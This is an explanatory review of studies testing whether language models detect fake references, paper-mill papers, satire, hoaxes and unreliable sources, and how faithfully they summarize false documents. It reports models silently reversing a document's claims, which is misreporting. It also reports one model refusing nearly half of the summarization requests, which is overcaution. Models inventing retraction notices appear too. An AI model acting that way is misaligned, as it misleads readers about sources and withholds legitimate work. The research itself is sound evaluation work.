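An invented reference shows that nobody checked the bibliography, but it doesn't necessarily mean that anyone made up the research. Of the affected NeurIPS papers, 92% contained only one or two invented references. Their authors may well have run real experiments and then asked a chatbot to fill gaps in the bibliography. A careful fabricator can pass a reference check by citing only real works, as Sokal did in his hoax. The *Cureus* paper that cited a bixonimania preprint would also have passed, because the preprint existed even though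 the disease didn't.

### Classifiers for paper mills

Paper mills sell manuscripts in bulk and seem to reuse templates, so software can look for repeated patterns even in fluent text. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, trained a version of BERT on titles and abstracts. Half of these training examples came from 2,202 cancer papers that journals had retracted over suspected links to paper mills, and half from papers the researchers presumed genuine. In two tests on other papers, the classifier caught 87% of the suspected mill papers. It wrongly flagged 4% of the genuine papers in one test and 1% in the other.

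The researchers then ran the classifier on 2.6 million cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024, and it flagged 9.9% of them. That is many more papers than the Problematic Paper Screener has flagged, but the evidence against each one is weaker, because a paper can resemble a retracted one without being fraudulent. Scancar and colleagues estimate that if mills had produced 10% of the papers, about 30% of the flags would be wrong. With the 1% false-alarm rate from the other test, about 8% of the flags would be wrong.

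Both rates may be different for ordinary papers. To avoid including undetected fakes, the researchers took most of their genuine examples from four leading journals, Nordic institutions and highly cited Taiwanese research. Only 101 of the training examples were genuine papers from Chinese institutions, all from the four leading journals. The classifier later flagged 36% of all cancer papers from China.

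Scancar and colleagues argue that the detector isn't simply reacting to Chinese authors' English, because it made few false alarms and 90% of the paper-mill papers it missed came from China. But the tests included few, if any, ordinary genuine papers from China, so the false-alarm rate for those papers is unknown.

Three journals are trying the classifier on new submissions, and their editors never reject a paper because of a flag alone. A developer who dropped every flagged paper from training data would lose more than a third of Chinese cancer research.

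The number of flagged papers peaked in 2022 and then fell slightly. Publishers may have become better at keeping mill papers out, or the index may not yet include all the latest papers. Mills may also have switched to new templates when chatbots became available. If so, a classifier trained on older retractions will miss more and more of their output.

### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts a paper, the checking is already done, so a model needs only a record of the retraction to flag the paper. Yet all three open models in Thelwall's study missed the same 125 of the 161 retracted papers.

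The models had learned something about retractions, though, because all three recognised the same 14 papers as retracted, when chance agreement would have produced fewer than one. But their explanations for the retractions were usually partly or entirely wrong. Gemma 3 correctly identified a retracted paper on superconductivity but attributed the retraction to data fabrication, while the journal's notice cited doubts about the origin of the materials and the processing of the data. When the models wrongly labelled a genuine paper as retracted, they often made up a detailed retraction notice.

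Many of the wrong answers included the explanation that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction. The models were apparently searching the text in front of them instead of using what they had learned. The results for three articles that Thelwall had mistakenly collected as sound support this. Their titles began with "RETRACTED:", and when the models were given the full texts, they identified the retraction in eight of nine answers.

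Three articles are too few for a reliable rate, but the large difference suggests that a warning in the context works far better than one that may have been in the training data. A product that retrieves papers could look each one up in Crossref's retraction data and place the result beside the text, where it would probably affect the model's output.

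## Can models recognise satire and discount unreliable sources?

Jokes and hoaxes rarely have a warning like "RETRACTED:" in the title, so a model usually has to infer from the wording, and perhaps the web address, that a text is unreliable. Most researchers test this by asking the model directly, for example whether a sentence is satirical. But chatbot users ask about topics such as budgets or sore eyes, so the model has to recognise a bad source without a hint and leave its claims out of the answer. Some models that can identify a bad source when asked still repeat its claims.

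### Explaining satire and spotting it

The best current models explain satire very well. *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (Gupta, Liu and Joshi, 2026) tested models on 500 articles from *The Onion* and 500 from *The Betoota Advocate*, an Australian satirical site. The models had to explain what real event or habit each article mocked and how the joke worked. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the answers from 1 to 5.

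Four small open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, averaged between 1.7 and 2.0 for identifying what the *Betoota* articles mocked. About half of their answers got the lowest possible score, and many of them restated the article's invented people and events as fact. Google's overview about eating rocks also restated invented material as fact. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, tested on 100 *Betoota* articles, averaged 4.5 for identifying what they mocked and 5.0 for the explanation.

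The researchers also tried a prompt based on the literary idea of an unreliable narrator, whose account the reader is meant to see through. It asked the model to identify the type of narrator, what the narrator presents, what the author really means, and how the gap between the two creates the satire. With this prompt, Llama 3.1 8B's average score for explaining *Betoota* articles rose from 2.8 to 3.6. A prompt with the same four steps but no literary terms usually helped more, so the benefit probably came from dividing the task into steps.

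These scores don't measure whether models can recognise satire, because asking a model for the target of a satire tells it that the text is satirical. All the articles were satirical, so a model that treated every text as satire would not have scored any lower. The explanation scores are less certain than the target scores. When three of the researchers rated 50 answers themselves, they agreed well about targets but poorly about explanations.

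Models do much worse at telling satire from sincere news when they see only one sentence at a time. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) used about 13,900 sentences from Romanian news and satire sites. People had labelled each sentence individually. Software then replaced some of the Romanian with English, German, French or Italian, because many Romanians abroad mix languages. Generic tags replaced names so that models could not rely on who was in the story.

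The scores below are macro F1, out of 100, which is the average of the F1 scores for satirical and factual sentences. For each type, F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where precision (P) is the share of the model's labels of that type that are right, and recall (R) is the share of the true cases it finds. Random guessing would score roughly 50 if the two types of sentence were equally common.

| Model | Original Romanian | Mixed languages | Mixed languages, checked by people |
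|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.9 | 37.0 | 36.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.2 | 68.1 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, finetuned | 78.3 | 77.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.3 | 69.5 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5 | Not tested | Not tested | 61.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | Not tested | 58.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Not tested | Not tested | 59.1 |

GPT-6 Astra does worse than the older GPT-5 in the last column, but the difference may mean little. The 391 checked sentences are all variants of at most 50 originals, so a few difficult originals could shift every score. Single sentences are also unusually hard to judge, because a good deadpan satirist writes many that could appear in a real newspaper. Without the headline, a person might miss the joke too.

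Several of the weaker models labelled most factual sentences as satire. Gemma 3 27B did so for 76% of the factual Romanian sentences, and for 98% after software had translated randomly chosen words in them. GPT-5 mini, the better model, mislabelled 26% to 30% of factual mixed-language sentences as satire. A search product that used it to discard satirical sentences would therefore lose over a quarter of ordinary news.

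### Learning the newspaper instead of the joke

Finetuning raised the scores a great deal, but a finetuned detector may learn to recognise publishers' styles rather than satire. Researchers have often built training data by labelling everything from *The Onion* as satire and everything from a newspaper as serious. A classifier trained this way can do well on those publishers but may fail on a satirical site that wasn't in its training data. Smădu and colleagues' data are less prone to this problem because people labelled each sentence individually.

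McHardy, Adel and Klinger (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Satire Detection*, tried to remove the publisher's influence. They gathered about 320,000 articles from four German-language newspapers and 9,600 from eleven satirical sources. Their network had a shared part that turned an article into numbers and two small classifiers that used those numbers, one to detect satire and one to name the publisher. In normal training, the shared part changes in whatever way reduces the classifiers' errors. McHardy and colleagues reversed this for the publisher. At each step, they updated the shared part's parameters θ by the rule

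θ ← θ − η(∂Jₛ/∂θ − λ ∂Jₚ/∂θ),

where Jₛ is the error in detecting satire, Jₚ is the error in naming the publisher, η is the size of the step and λ is the strength of the reversal. Because of the minus sign before λ, each update makes satire easier to detect and the publisher harder to identify.

With λ at 0.2, the publisher classifier defaulted to the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, the newspaper with the most articles, 98% of the time. The F1 score for satirical articles fell only slightly, from 66.5 to 66.0. *Der Postillon*, a satirical site, opens its stories with "dpo", a play on the German news agency dpa. In one example, the ordinary network focused only on "dpo", while the adversarially trained one focused on "series of murders" instead.

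The experiment gives only moderate evidence that the ordinary network relied on publishers. A classifier using the network's features named the right publisher 55.7% of the time, while always guessing the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* would have been right 53.9%. The test articles came from the same 15 publications as the training articles, so the experiment did not test whether the adversarially trained network would do better on a new satirical site, which was its purpose. When the researchers increased λ to 0.7, the F1 for satire fell to 56.6, which suggests that some cues identify both satire and its publisher.

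Another way to control for the publisher is to compare texts that are almost identical. *Reverse-Engineering Satire* (2019) describes Unfun.me, an online game that collects pairs of headlines, one satirical and one that looks serious. Changing a single word is often enough to make a satirical headline sound like real news. A detector that separates such pairs can't be relying on the newspaper's style, since both headlines share it. The pairs also show that a joke may depend on very few words, which explains why a paraphrase can easily lose it.

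### Hoaxes on Wikipedia

Wikipedia hoaxes are harder to recognise than satire because their writers try to pass them off as real encyclopedia articles. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied 21,218 articles that Wikipedia's editors had flagged as hoaxes and deleted. Of these, 90% were flagged within an hour of being checked by the volunteers who review new pages, but about 1% lasted more than a year. An article about the "Bicholim conflict", a war that never happened, held Wikipedia's "good article" status for five years.

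Kumar and colleagues showed people pairs of articles, one hoax and one genuine, and asked which was the hoax. The participants couldn't search the web or follow links. They chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 86% for a classifier on the same pairs and 50% for guessing. People tended to believe articles that looked well formatted.

The classifier used information that the participants lacked, namely the number of other Wikipedia articles that had mentioned the subject before its own page existed and the page creator's past edits. Other articles usually mention a real river before anyone writes a page about it, while hoaxers often register an account just to post the hoax. The result therefore shows that information from outside a page helps detect hoaxes, not that software reads them more critically than people do. A language model that gets only the page's text is closer to the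 participants' position.

In *Hoaxpedia*, Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke (2024) tested hoax detection from the text alone, using 311 hoaxes and about 30,000 genuine articles on similar subjects. The two groups had nearly the same style. In both, at least half of the sentences had over 20 words, and a standard readability formula put the typical hoax at a school grade of 9.5 and the typical genuine article at 9.4.

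A finetuned RoBERTa model reached an F1 of 0.84 for hoaxes when there were two genuine articles for each hoax, and 0.79 when there were a hundred. Its scores dropped to about 0.6 when it was given only the first sentence of each article. Four general chat models did poorly without finetuning, and the best of them, Llama 2 13B, reached a macro F1 of at most 0.59. All four were small models from 2023 or 2024, so current models would presumably do better.

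The chat models did predict the words of hoaxes less well than those of genuine articles. Prior exposure to the genuine articles is a simpler explanation for this than an ability to detect falsehood. Developers train nearly every language model on Wikipedia, so the training data probably included many of the genuine articles, while editors had deleted the hoaxes.

Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke also trained a simple classifier using only the months in which people had edited each page. It scored 0.88 with two genuine articles per hoax, slightly better than RoBERTa with the full text. But edits to hoaxes clustered at the beginning and end of their history, and the researchers attribute the later cluster to discussion about deleting them. The classifier may partly have detected that Wikipedia's editors had already found the hoax, so it would be less useful for a hoax that nobody had questioned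 yet.

### The SMeL Test

Recognising an unreliable source is useful only if the model then treats its claims differently. In *The SMeL Test* (SMeL stands for Synthetic Media Literacy), Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) measured whether models do this. They invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so that no model could know about them from training. GPT-4o then wrote documents about each one in the style of seven sources, listed here roughly from most to least trustworthy: *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, the discussion site Reddit, 4chan, a fan fiction site, and rambling conspiratorial texts with no named author.

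One invented agency was the National Institute for Disability Prevention and Rehabilitation Services. Its annual budget was $11 billion in the encyclopedia's version, but in the fan fiction a tired mother looking for help for her son recalls reading that it was $9.5 billion. The model received such documents with their web addresses, mixed with unrelated web pages, and was told to judge the quality of the sources and discard the less trustworthy ones.

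In the first of three tasks, the only relevant document came from 4chan, the fan fiction site or an unnamed author. When asked for a fact such as the budget, the model was supposed to reply "I don't know". The second task added a reliable document with a slightly different figure, and the model was supposed to give the reliable figure. In the third, the model wrote a factual summary from one reliable and one unreliable document, each containing a fact that the other lacked. Including the unreliable document's fact counted as an error.

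The table shows the error rates when the unreliable source was fan fiction. The last two columns average the results for the three reliable sources.

| Model | Fan fiction is the only source | Fan fiction contradicts a reliable source | Summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 26.3% | 39.0% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 3.9% | 37.9% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 4.7% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 10.7% | 13.8% |

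The lowest error rate on the first task, across all models and all three sources, was 37%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro with 4chan. Most of the other models repeated the unreliable figure more than 90% of the time. Yet when Ahdritz and Kleiman asked which sources were better, all of the models could identify them. The second task confirms that the models were sensitive to quality, because o3 almost always chose an encyclopedia over fan fiction, though it used the fan fiction when it had no other source.

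Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do better on all three tasks, but their figures clearly support this only for the second. On the first, o3 was as bad as GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model. On the third, o3 was worse than GPT-4o with fan fiction, 4chan and unnamed authors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, was the best in the table on both of these tasks, so the difference may lie in how each company trained its model. Larger models weren't consistently better. On the first task, the version of Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters was about as credulous as the one with 4 billion.

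Gemini could recognise a bad source and still use it, as its written reasoning shows. In one case, it wrote early on that fan fiction is creative writing and that it should use the document with caution. It then drafted a sentence saying the agency might run grant programs, which only the fan fiction mentioned. The final summary included the story's "Climate Resilience Grant Program" by name. Ahdritz and Kleiman found that Gemini often stopped following its own warnings as its reasoning got longer.

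A model wrote the documents and may have exaggerated the differences in style, so the researchers repeated the second task with 413 pairs of real news articles from 2016 and 2017. Each pair had one article from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, with a trivial contradiction inserted, such as the colour of a politician's shirt. Most models did worse. GPT-4o's error rate rose from an average of 20% on the invented material to 29%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 9% to 24%. Unreliable news sites imitate real newspapers, so their articles are harder to distinguish from Reuters than a 4chan post is from a *New York Times* article.

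The test has two weaknesses that affect the alarming first result. The instruction to discard "less trustworthy" sources makes sense when two documents disagree but is ambiguous when only one is relevant. The first task also had no version in which the only source was reliable, so we can't tell how much of Gemini's lower error rate comes from better judgement of sources and how much from a general tendency to reply "I don't know". Gemini did give that reply more often than o3 on the second task, where "I don't know" was the wrong answer.

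All the tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones. In NPR's test in July 2026, chatbots debunked about three quarters of false news stories, which suggests that recent products can do fairly well when reliable pages exist. That test resembles the second task but provides little evidence about the first, where there are no better sources to find.

### Invented medical details

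A false claim can also come from the user. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, wrote 300 short patient cases and had physicians check them. Each case contained one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. They measured how often models elaborated on the invention as though it were real. Medical Economics (2025) reports rates as high as 83% when the prompt contained no safeguard.

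A prompt that urged caution reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, made no significant difference. Errors were slightly more likely in shorter versions of the cases. Some chatbots might therefore have described bixonimania even without the planted pages.

In a larger study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, Omar's team tested whether models accept false medical advice more readily from some kinds of text than from others. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* reports that the false claims came from social media discussions, real hospital discharge notes to which the team had added one false recommendation, and 300 simulated cases. Models received each claim once in neutral form and ten times with a common fallacy, such as circular reasoning.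 That made 3.4 million prompts across 20 models, although Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the announcement from the researchers' own institution, mentions only nine models and over a million prompts.

Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that misinformation fooled models more often in discharge notes than in social media discussions. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) gives the example of a note that told a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to "drink cold milk". *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that larger models tended to be less susceptible, with exceptions.

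*Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* interprets the study as evidence for "clinical language shielding", in which medical terms and plausible reasoning make a false claim seem credible. That may well be right, and it fits the citation of bixonimania in *Cureus*. But the discharge notes and social media texts differed in more than their language. The social media texts contained health myths, many of which other websites have presumably debunked, while the false recommendations in the discharge notes were new and each appeared in an otherwise genuine note. To isolate the effect of clinical language, researchers would have to put the same false claim into both a discharge note and a forum post.

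A model may also have reason to trust a discharge note, since doctors write them and they are generally a better source than strangers on a forum. Giving them more weight is what the SMeL Test rewards. The model's mistake was to let a good source override medical knowledge that it probably had. Models need to check claims as well as judge sources, because fabricators choose formats that readers trust. A model could judge only the source when the SMeL Test used invented agencies, but it could have compared the advice about a bleeding oesophagus with everything else it had learned about the condition.

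### What should a model do when its only source is poor?

The first task in the SMeL Test treats "I don't know" as the only right answer when a budget figure comes from fan fiction. That answer is better than stating the figure as fact, but a person could give a more useful one, such as that the only mention they found was in fan fiction, which put the budget at $9.5 billion. Ahdritz and Kleiman's prompt ruled this out by telling models to write only the answer or "I don't know". Some of the models that failed might have attributed the figure properly if the response format had allowed it.

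If a chatbot says only "I don't know", the reader also can't tell whether it found nothing or found something unreliable. Someone who has just read that Cape Breton will get its own time zone needs to hear that the claim comes from a satirical site. Otherwise, they may go on believing it. When a patient's case contains an invented detail, such as a made-up test, refusing to answer would mean ignoring the genuine information in the rest of the case. The model could discuss the real symptoms and say that it doesn't recognise the test.

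How poor a source has to be before a model should stop relying on it depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose that a correct answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and abstaining scores 0. If the source has a probability p of being right, answering has an expected score of p − c(1 − p), which is positive only when

p > c / (1 + c).

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, a source that is right 60% of the time is worth using. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, the source has to be right more than 90% of the time. A Reddit comment may therefore be good enough for the opening hours of a café but not for the dose of a drug. In a related study of orthodontics, *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 questions, 45 of which named something that doesn't exist. They graded the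 errors by severity because an invented treatment protocol could affect a patient in a way that an invented citation might not.

Models can also abstain too often. On the real news articles, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "I don't know" 22% of the time. When the researchers asked it to explain one of these answers, it replied that one document described Colin Powell in a yellow shirt and another in a pink one, and that the Reuters document was more trustworthy. That was enough information to choose the Reuters version. If a model abstained whenever two pages disagreed, anyone could also suppress a true answer by publishing a false one.

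Readers may overlook an attribution that comes late, like Meta AI's caveat in NPR's test, so an answer based on a poor source should name that source before repeating the claim, or at least in the same sentence. Even then, "according to a preprint" would not have warned many people about bixonimania, because a preprint sounds respectable to anyone who doesn't know that nobody has reviewed it. The answer would also have to state what is wrong with the source.

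## Do AI summaries warn readers about implausible claims?

Someone who asks a chatbot to summarize a fabricated study wants to know its claims, and would presumably also want to know that nobody ran the study. As with Sokal's article, a summary that repeats the false claim spreads it, and one that corrects the claim without saying so misreports the document in a way the reader can't notice.

Suppose a clinic publishes an invented study in which 4,000 adults cured their migraines with a daily teaspoon of seawater. A model could summarize it in at least four ways.

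| Approach | Example | Accurate about the document? | Warns the reader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | A study of 4,000 adults found that a daily teaspoon of seawater cures migraine. | Yes | No |
| Attribution | According to the document, a study of 4,000 adults found that a daily teaspoon of seawater cures migraine. | Yes | Barely |
| Separate warning | A study of 4,000 adults found that a daily teaspoon of seawater cures migraine. [Note: no good evidence supports this.] | Yes | Yes |
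| Silent reversal | A study of 4,000 adults found that a daily teaspoon of seawater does not cure migraine. | No | No |

Silent reversal turns a fake study into apparent evidence, even though the reader ends up with a true belief about seawater. A doctor collecting research on migraine would count the study as a sound trial with a negative result, and a fact-checker would conclude that the clinic had made no false claim. A model that reverses whatever contradicts its training could also reverse a real discovery published after its training.

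A separate warning avoids the dilemma by keeping the source's claim apart from the model's assessment of it. Most models rarely write one.

### The same document with a true or a false claim

Zahraei and colleagues built a test called FaithConflict to see whether models summarize a document less accurately when its claim contradicts what they have learned. It contains 940 pairs of documents, which average 264 words each. The two documents in a pair announce the conclusion of a large study and are identical except for the claim. In one pair, the first document says infants should sleep on their backs to reduce the risk of sudden death, and the second says they should sleep on their stomachs.

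The researchers asked 22 checkpoints to summarize every document in one sentence. Checkpoints are saved versions of models, and some of these came from different stages of the same model's training. Another model, Qwen 2.5 32B, then sorted the summaries into eight types. The last column below shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o on 386 documents that made false or prejudiced claims about health, science or social groups.

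| Type | What the model does | Counts as faithful? | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain report | Reports the claim at full strength | Yes | 59.8% |
| Separate warning | Reports the claim and adds a distinct note | Yes | 0.5% |
| Hedging | Weakens "confirmed" to "claims", or adds "according to the document" | No | 11.7% |
| Editorial label | Inserts a word such as "falsely" or "debunked" | No | 9.6% |
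| Appended correction | Reports the claim, then contradicts it | No | 2.6% |
| Recasting | Treats the document as fiction, satire or a thought experiment | No | 0.0% |
| Refusal | Declines to summarize | No | 1.3% |
| Silent reversal | Reports the opposite claim as the document's own | No | 14.5% |

Only about one in eight of GPT-4o's summaries openly challenged the claim with a warning, label or correction. Slightly more reversed the claim without noting the change. For example, one document reported that the children of same-sex parents are psychologically damaged, but GPT-4o's summary described the study as finding "no evidence" of harm.

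To compare models, Zahraei and colleagues calculated a gap:

gap = faithfulness rate on agreeable claims − faithfulness rate on opposed claims.

An agreeable claim matches what models have generally learned, and an opposed claim contradicts it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarized 99.0% of the documents with agreeable claims and 66.7% of those with opposed claims, a gap of 32.3 percentage points.

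The first three columns of figures in the next table cover all 940 pairs. The last column covers only the 386 documents in the previous table.

| Model | Faithful, agreeable claims | Faithful, opposed claims | Gap in points | Silent reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1% | 89.9% | 7.2 | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.7% | 69.6% | 26.1 | 27.5% |
| Tulu 3 70B, before preference optimization | 97.1% | 92.9% | 4.2 | 6.2% |
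| Tulu 3 70B, after preference optimization | 96.7% | 65.5% | 31.2 | 46.9% |
| GPT-4o | 99.1% | 78.6% | 20.5 | 14.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 66.7% | 32.3 | 1.3% |

All 22 checkpoints had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 points. Even the smallest gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because that checkpoint was faithful only to the agreeable version in 70 pairs and only to the opposed version in 35. The gap was close to zero on contested political, moral and scientific questions, so models seem to depart from a source mainly when they have learned a definite answer.

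Claude had the largest gap but almost never reversed a claim. Instead, it refused to summarize 46.6% of the 386 documents. Tulu 3 70B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had nearly the same gap because it reversed the claim in almost half of them. A refusal is unhelpful but, unlike a reversal, it alerts the reader that something is wrong. The gap counts both as equally bad, so it is a poor guide to which model a reader should trust.

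Separate warnings were rare from nearly every model. Across all the opposed claims, Claude added warnings to 2.1% of its summaries, and the Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 models never did. Google's Gemma 3 27B added them most often, to 10.0% of its summaries overall and 24.4% on the 386 documents. The instruction to summarize each document in one sentence probably discouraged warnings, because it left little room for them. Asking for a paragraph might have produced more.

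### Larger models and preference optimization

Larger models usually had larger gaps. Llama's gap rose from 7.2 points with 8 billion parameters to 26.1 with 70 billion, and four other families showed smaller increases. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that better models are less faithful, but size alone can't be the reason, because before preference optimization the larger Tulu 3 model had a smaller gap than the 8-billion-parameter one (4.2 points against 6.3).

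After finetuning on example answers, most of these models went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. DPO raised the gap from 6.3 to 26.1 points in the smaller Tulu 3 model and from 4.2 to 31.2 in the larger one. It roughly doubled the gap in OLMo 3.

The researchers also argue that DPO trains away the hedges and disclaimers that would have shown readers a claim had been changed, but their figures don't quite support this. In Tulu 3 70B, DPO raised hedging from 2.3% to 4.9% on the 386 documents and silent reversals from 6.2% to 46.9%.

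Safety training, which teaches models not to repeat dangerous or prejudiced claims, accounted for less than a fifth of the gap on safety-related documents, at least in one model family. Zahraei and colleagues trained their own models with and without the safety examples. After DPO, the gap on these documents was 40.4 points with the examples and 32.9 without them. Removing the examples slightly increased the gap on factual and mathematical claims.

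A more general preference for true statements may explain much of the rest. Zahraei and colleagues tested the Tulu 3 reward model, which scores answers in place of a human rater, on matched pairs of answers about documents, one faithful and one not. It preferred the faithful answer 97.4% of the time on contested questions, but only 23.1% of the time when the document made a plain factual error, such as saying that the Sun orbits the Earth. Raters normally want true answers, so a model trained to please them could easily learn to give a true statement even when the user had asked what a document claimed.

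### Is a hedge really a failure?

The test defines faithfulness more strictly than many readers would want. It accepts a separate warning but rejects "according to the document", the most common way careful writers report a claim without endorsing it. The rationale is that the documents present their claims as confirmed, so a summary that weakens "confirmed" to "claims" misstates the source's confidence. That objection is fair for "allegedly" but not for "according to the document", which attributes the claim without weakening it.

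If hedged summaries counted as faithful, GPT-4o's gap would fall from 20.5 to 14.9 points. Claude's gap consists largely of refusals, which made up 19.4% of its responses to all the opposed claims. Both models would still have a substantial gap, so the scoring rule affects the headline figures but not the overall finding.

Recasting a document as fiction, satire or something similar is the strangest category to count as a failure. When Zahraei and colleagues repeated the test with an instruction to reason step by step before summarizing, Claude recast 57.5% of the 386 documents, and no other model exceeded 7.5%. One of Claude's summaries called a document with an anti-Muslim claim "a fabricated and misleading text". The test counts this as unfaithful, but it is correct, because the researchers had made up every study in the test. A person who pasted in such a document would probably find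 that summary more useful than one that simply reported the claim.

Claude also recast about 31% of the documents whose claims were agreeable. This was again justified, because those studies were invented too. But the test includes no genuine research announcements, so it doesn't show whether Claude would also dismiss some of those. Warnings don't help readers much if a model attaches them to sound research nearly as often as to fakes.

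The test provides only indirect evidence about satire. The researchers deliberately wrote the documents in sober institutional prose, without exaggeration or mock solemnity, so that no model could reject a claim because the text looked unreliable. If a model's summary correctly identified an article from *The Onion* as satire, the rules would count it as a failure.

Style clearly affects how models respond. Zahraei and colleagues also had seven models summarize 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. When asked only to summarize, the models were unfaithful in 37% to 46% of cases, but silent reversals almost disappeared, occurring in two of 4,592 responses across both sets of instructions. Most failures were hedges, but "the writer claims" is arguably the most accurate wording for a summary of an anonymous post, so the true failure rate on these posts may be far lower.

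The judging model's accuracy is a smaller concern. Five people labelled 100 of the summaries as faithful or not, and their majority verdict matched the model's on all 100. A model with a 3% error rate could still have matched them all by chance, and the summaries all came from one model. A 3% error rate couldn't produce a 30-point gap, though it might matter for a gap of four points.

A model that agrees with experts on one task may agree with them less on another. *ReLay* (2026) describes a test of plain-language summaries of medical research. GPT-5.2 agreed with the majority of medical annotators on 90.9% of claims when checking accuracy, but agreement was only 60% when it judged whether summaries reinforced a bias. The accuracy check is a useful alternative to a single faithfulness score because it compares sentences that restate the study with the study's abstract, and sentences that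 add background with other medical literature. A warning would count as added background, so a model could include one without appearing to misreport the source.

### How conclusions broaden in summaries of real research

A summary can also overstate a claim. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: dropping the limits on who or what it applies to, moving a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

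One abstract reported that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary omitted the doses and the 26-week period, and described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

Peters and Chin-Yee found at least one such broad conclusion in 20 of 100 medical abstracts. The table shows how many summaries of those abstracts contained one, first with a simple request and then with an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

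| Model | Simple request | Instruction to be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Human experts did much better. The researchers compared three of the models' summaries of 100 full articles with summaries that specialists had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion. The specialists' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles in this respect, but the specialists were writing for other doctors, and a university press office might have been less careful.

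Some of the changes are trivial. The researchers counted it as broadening when a finding that coffee "did not result in" more premature heartbeats became a statement that coffee "does not" increase them. They didn't assess whether the broader conclusions were justified, and some probably were. The dulaglutide summary left out the dose and the length of the trial, which is more serious.

None of these papers was a known fake, but the tendency of AI summaries to drop details is worrying for fabricated science, because the details are sometimes the only warning. The second bixonimania preprint described its participants as "fifty made-up individuals". A summary that reported only that blue light turns eyelids pink would have left out this admission.

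Models also pass on exaggeration that they can detect. In medical abstracts, "spin" means presenting a result more favourably than the data justify. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) reports that models identified spin accurately when asked about it, but that it still affected their interpretation of the results more than it affected that of clinicians and medical researchers. The models also carried the spin into their plain-language summaries. These experiments covered only cancer research. Gemini had already noted that the fan fiction about a government agency was creative writing, but its summary failed in the same way.

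### Do better instructions help?

The instruction to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion overall, though the estimate is imprecise and the increase could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.3 times. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy might have made inaccuracy more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this explanation. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, but people using an ordinary chat window generally can't change this setting.

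Zahraei and colleagues had more success with a detailed instruction to report only what the document stated and add no knowledge, opinion or judgment. Faithfulness to opposed claims rose by a median of 8.8 points across 15 checkpoints, and GPT-4o's rose from 78.6% to 96.1%. The researchers still conclude that prompting is not a solution, citing two summaries in which GPT-4o silently reversed a claim despite the instruction. But in runs without a general system prompt, the instruction cut GPT-4o's silent reversals from 8.7% to 0.6%.

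Other results better support their pessimism. Four of the 15 checkpoints became less faithful. On documents containing social stereotypes, Gemma 3 12B fell from 86.9% to 60.6%, because it had often reported the claim with a warning, which the instruction prohibited.

When the instruction works, GPT-4o accurately reports the document's claim that a large study found vaccines permanently alter human DNA, but it doesn't warn the reader that this is false. A better instruction would probably ask the model to report the claim without softening it, then separately note anything that looks false or fabricated. Zahraei and colleagues did not test such an instruction.

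The researchers rebuilt the preference pairs for the smaller Tulu 3 model so that a faithful summary of a false document counted as the better answer, then repeated DPO. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. They didn't check whether retraining had also made the model more willing to give harmful answers.

In Gemma 3 27B, a pattern of internal activity differed between the true and false versions of a document. Adjusting it while the model wrote raised faithfulness from 76% to 93% on 100 documents. One end of the pattern corresponded to words like "according" and the other to words like "despite" and "unfortunately", so it seems to control whether the model reports a source or distances itself from it. This is promising, but a stronger adjustment made the results worse again, and adjusting the pattern wouldn't by itself produce a warning.

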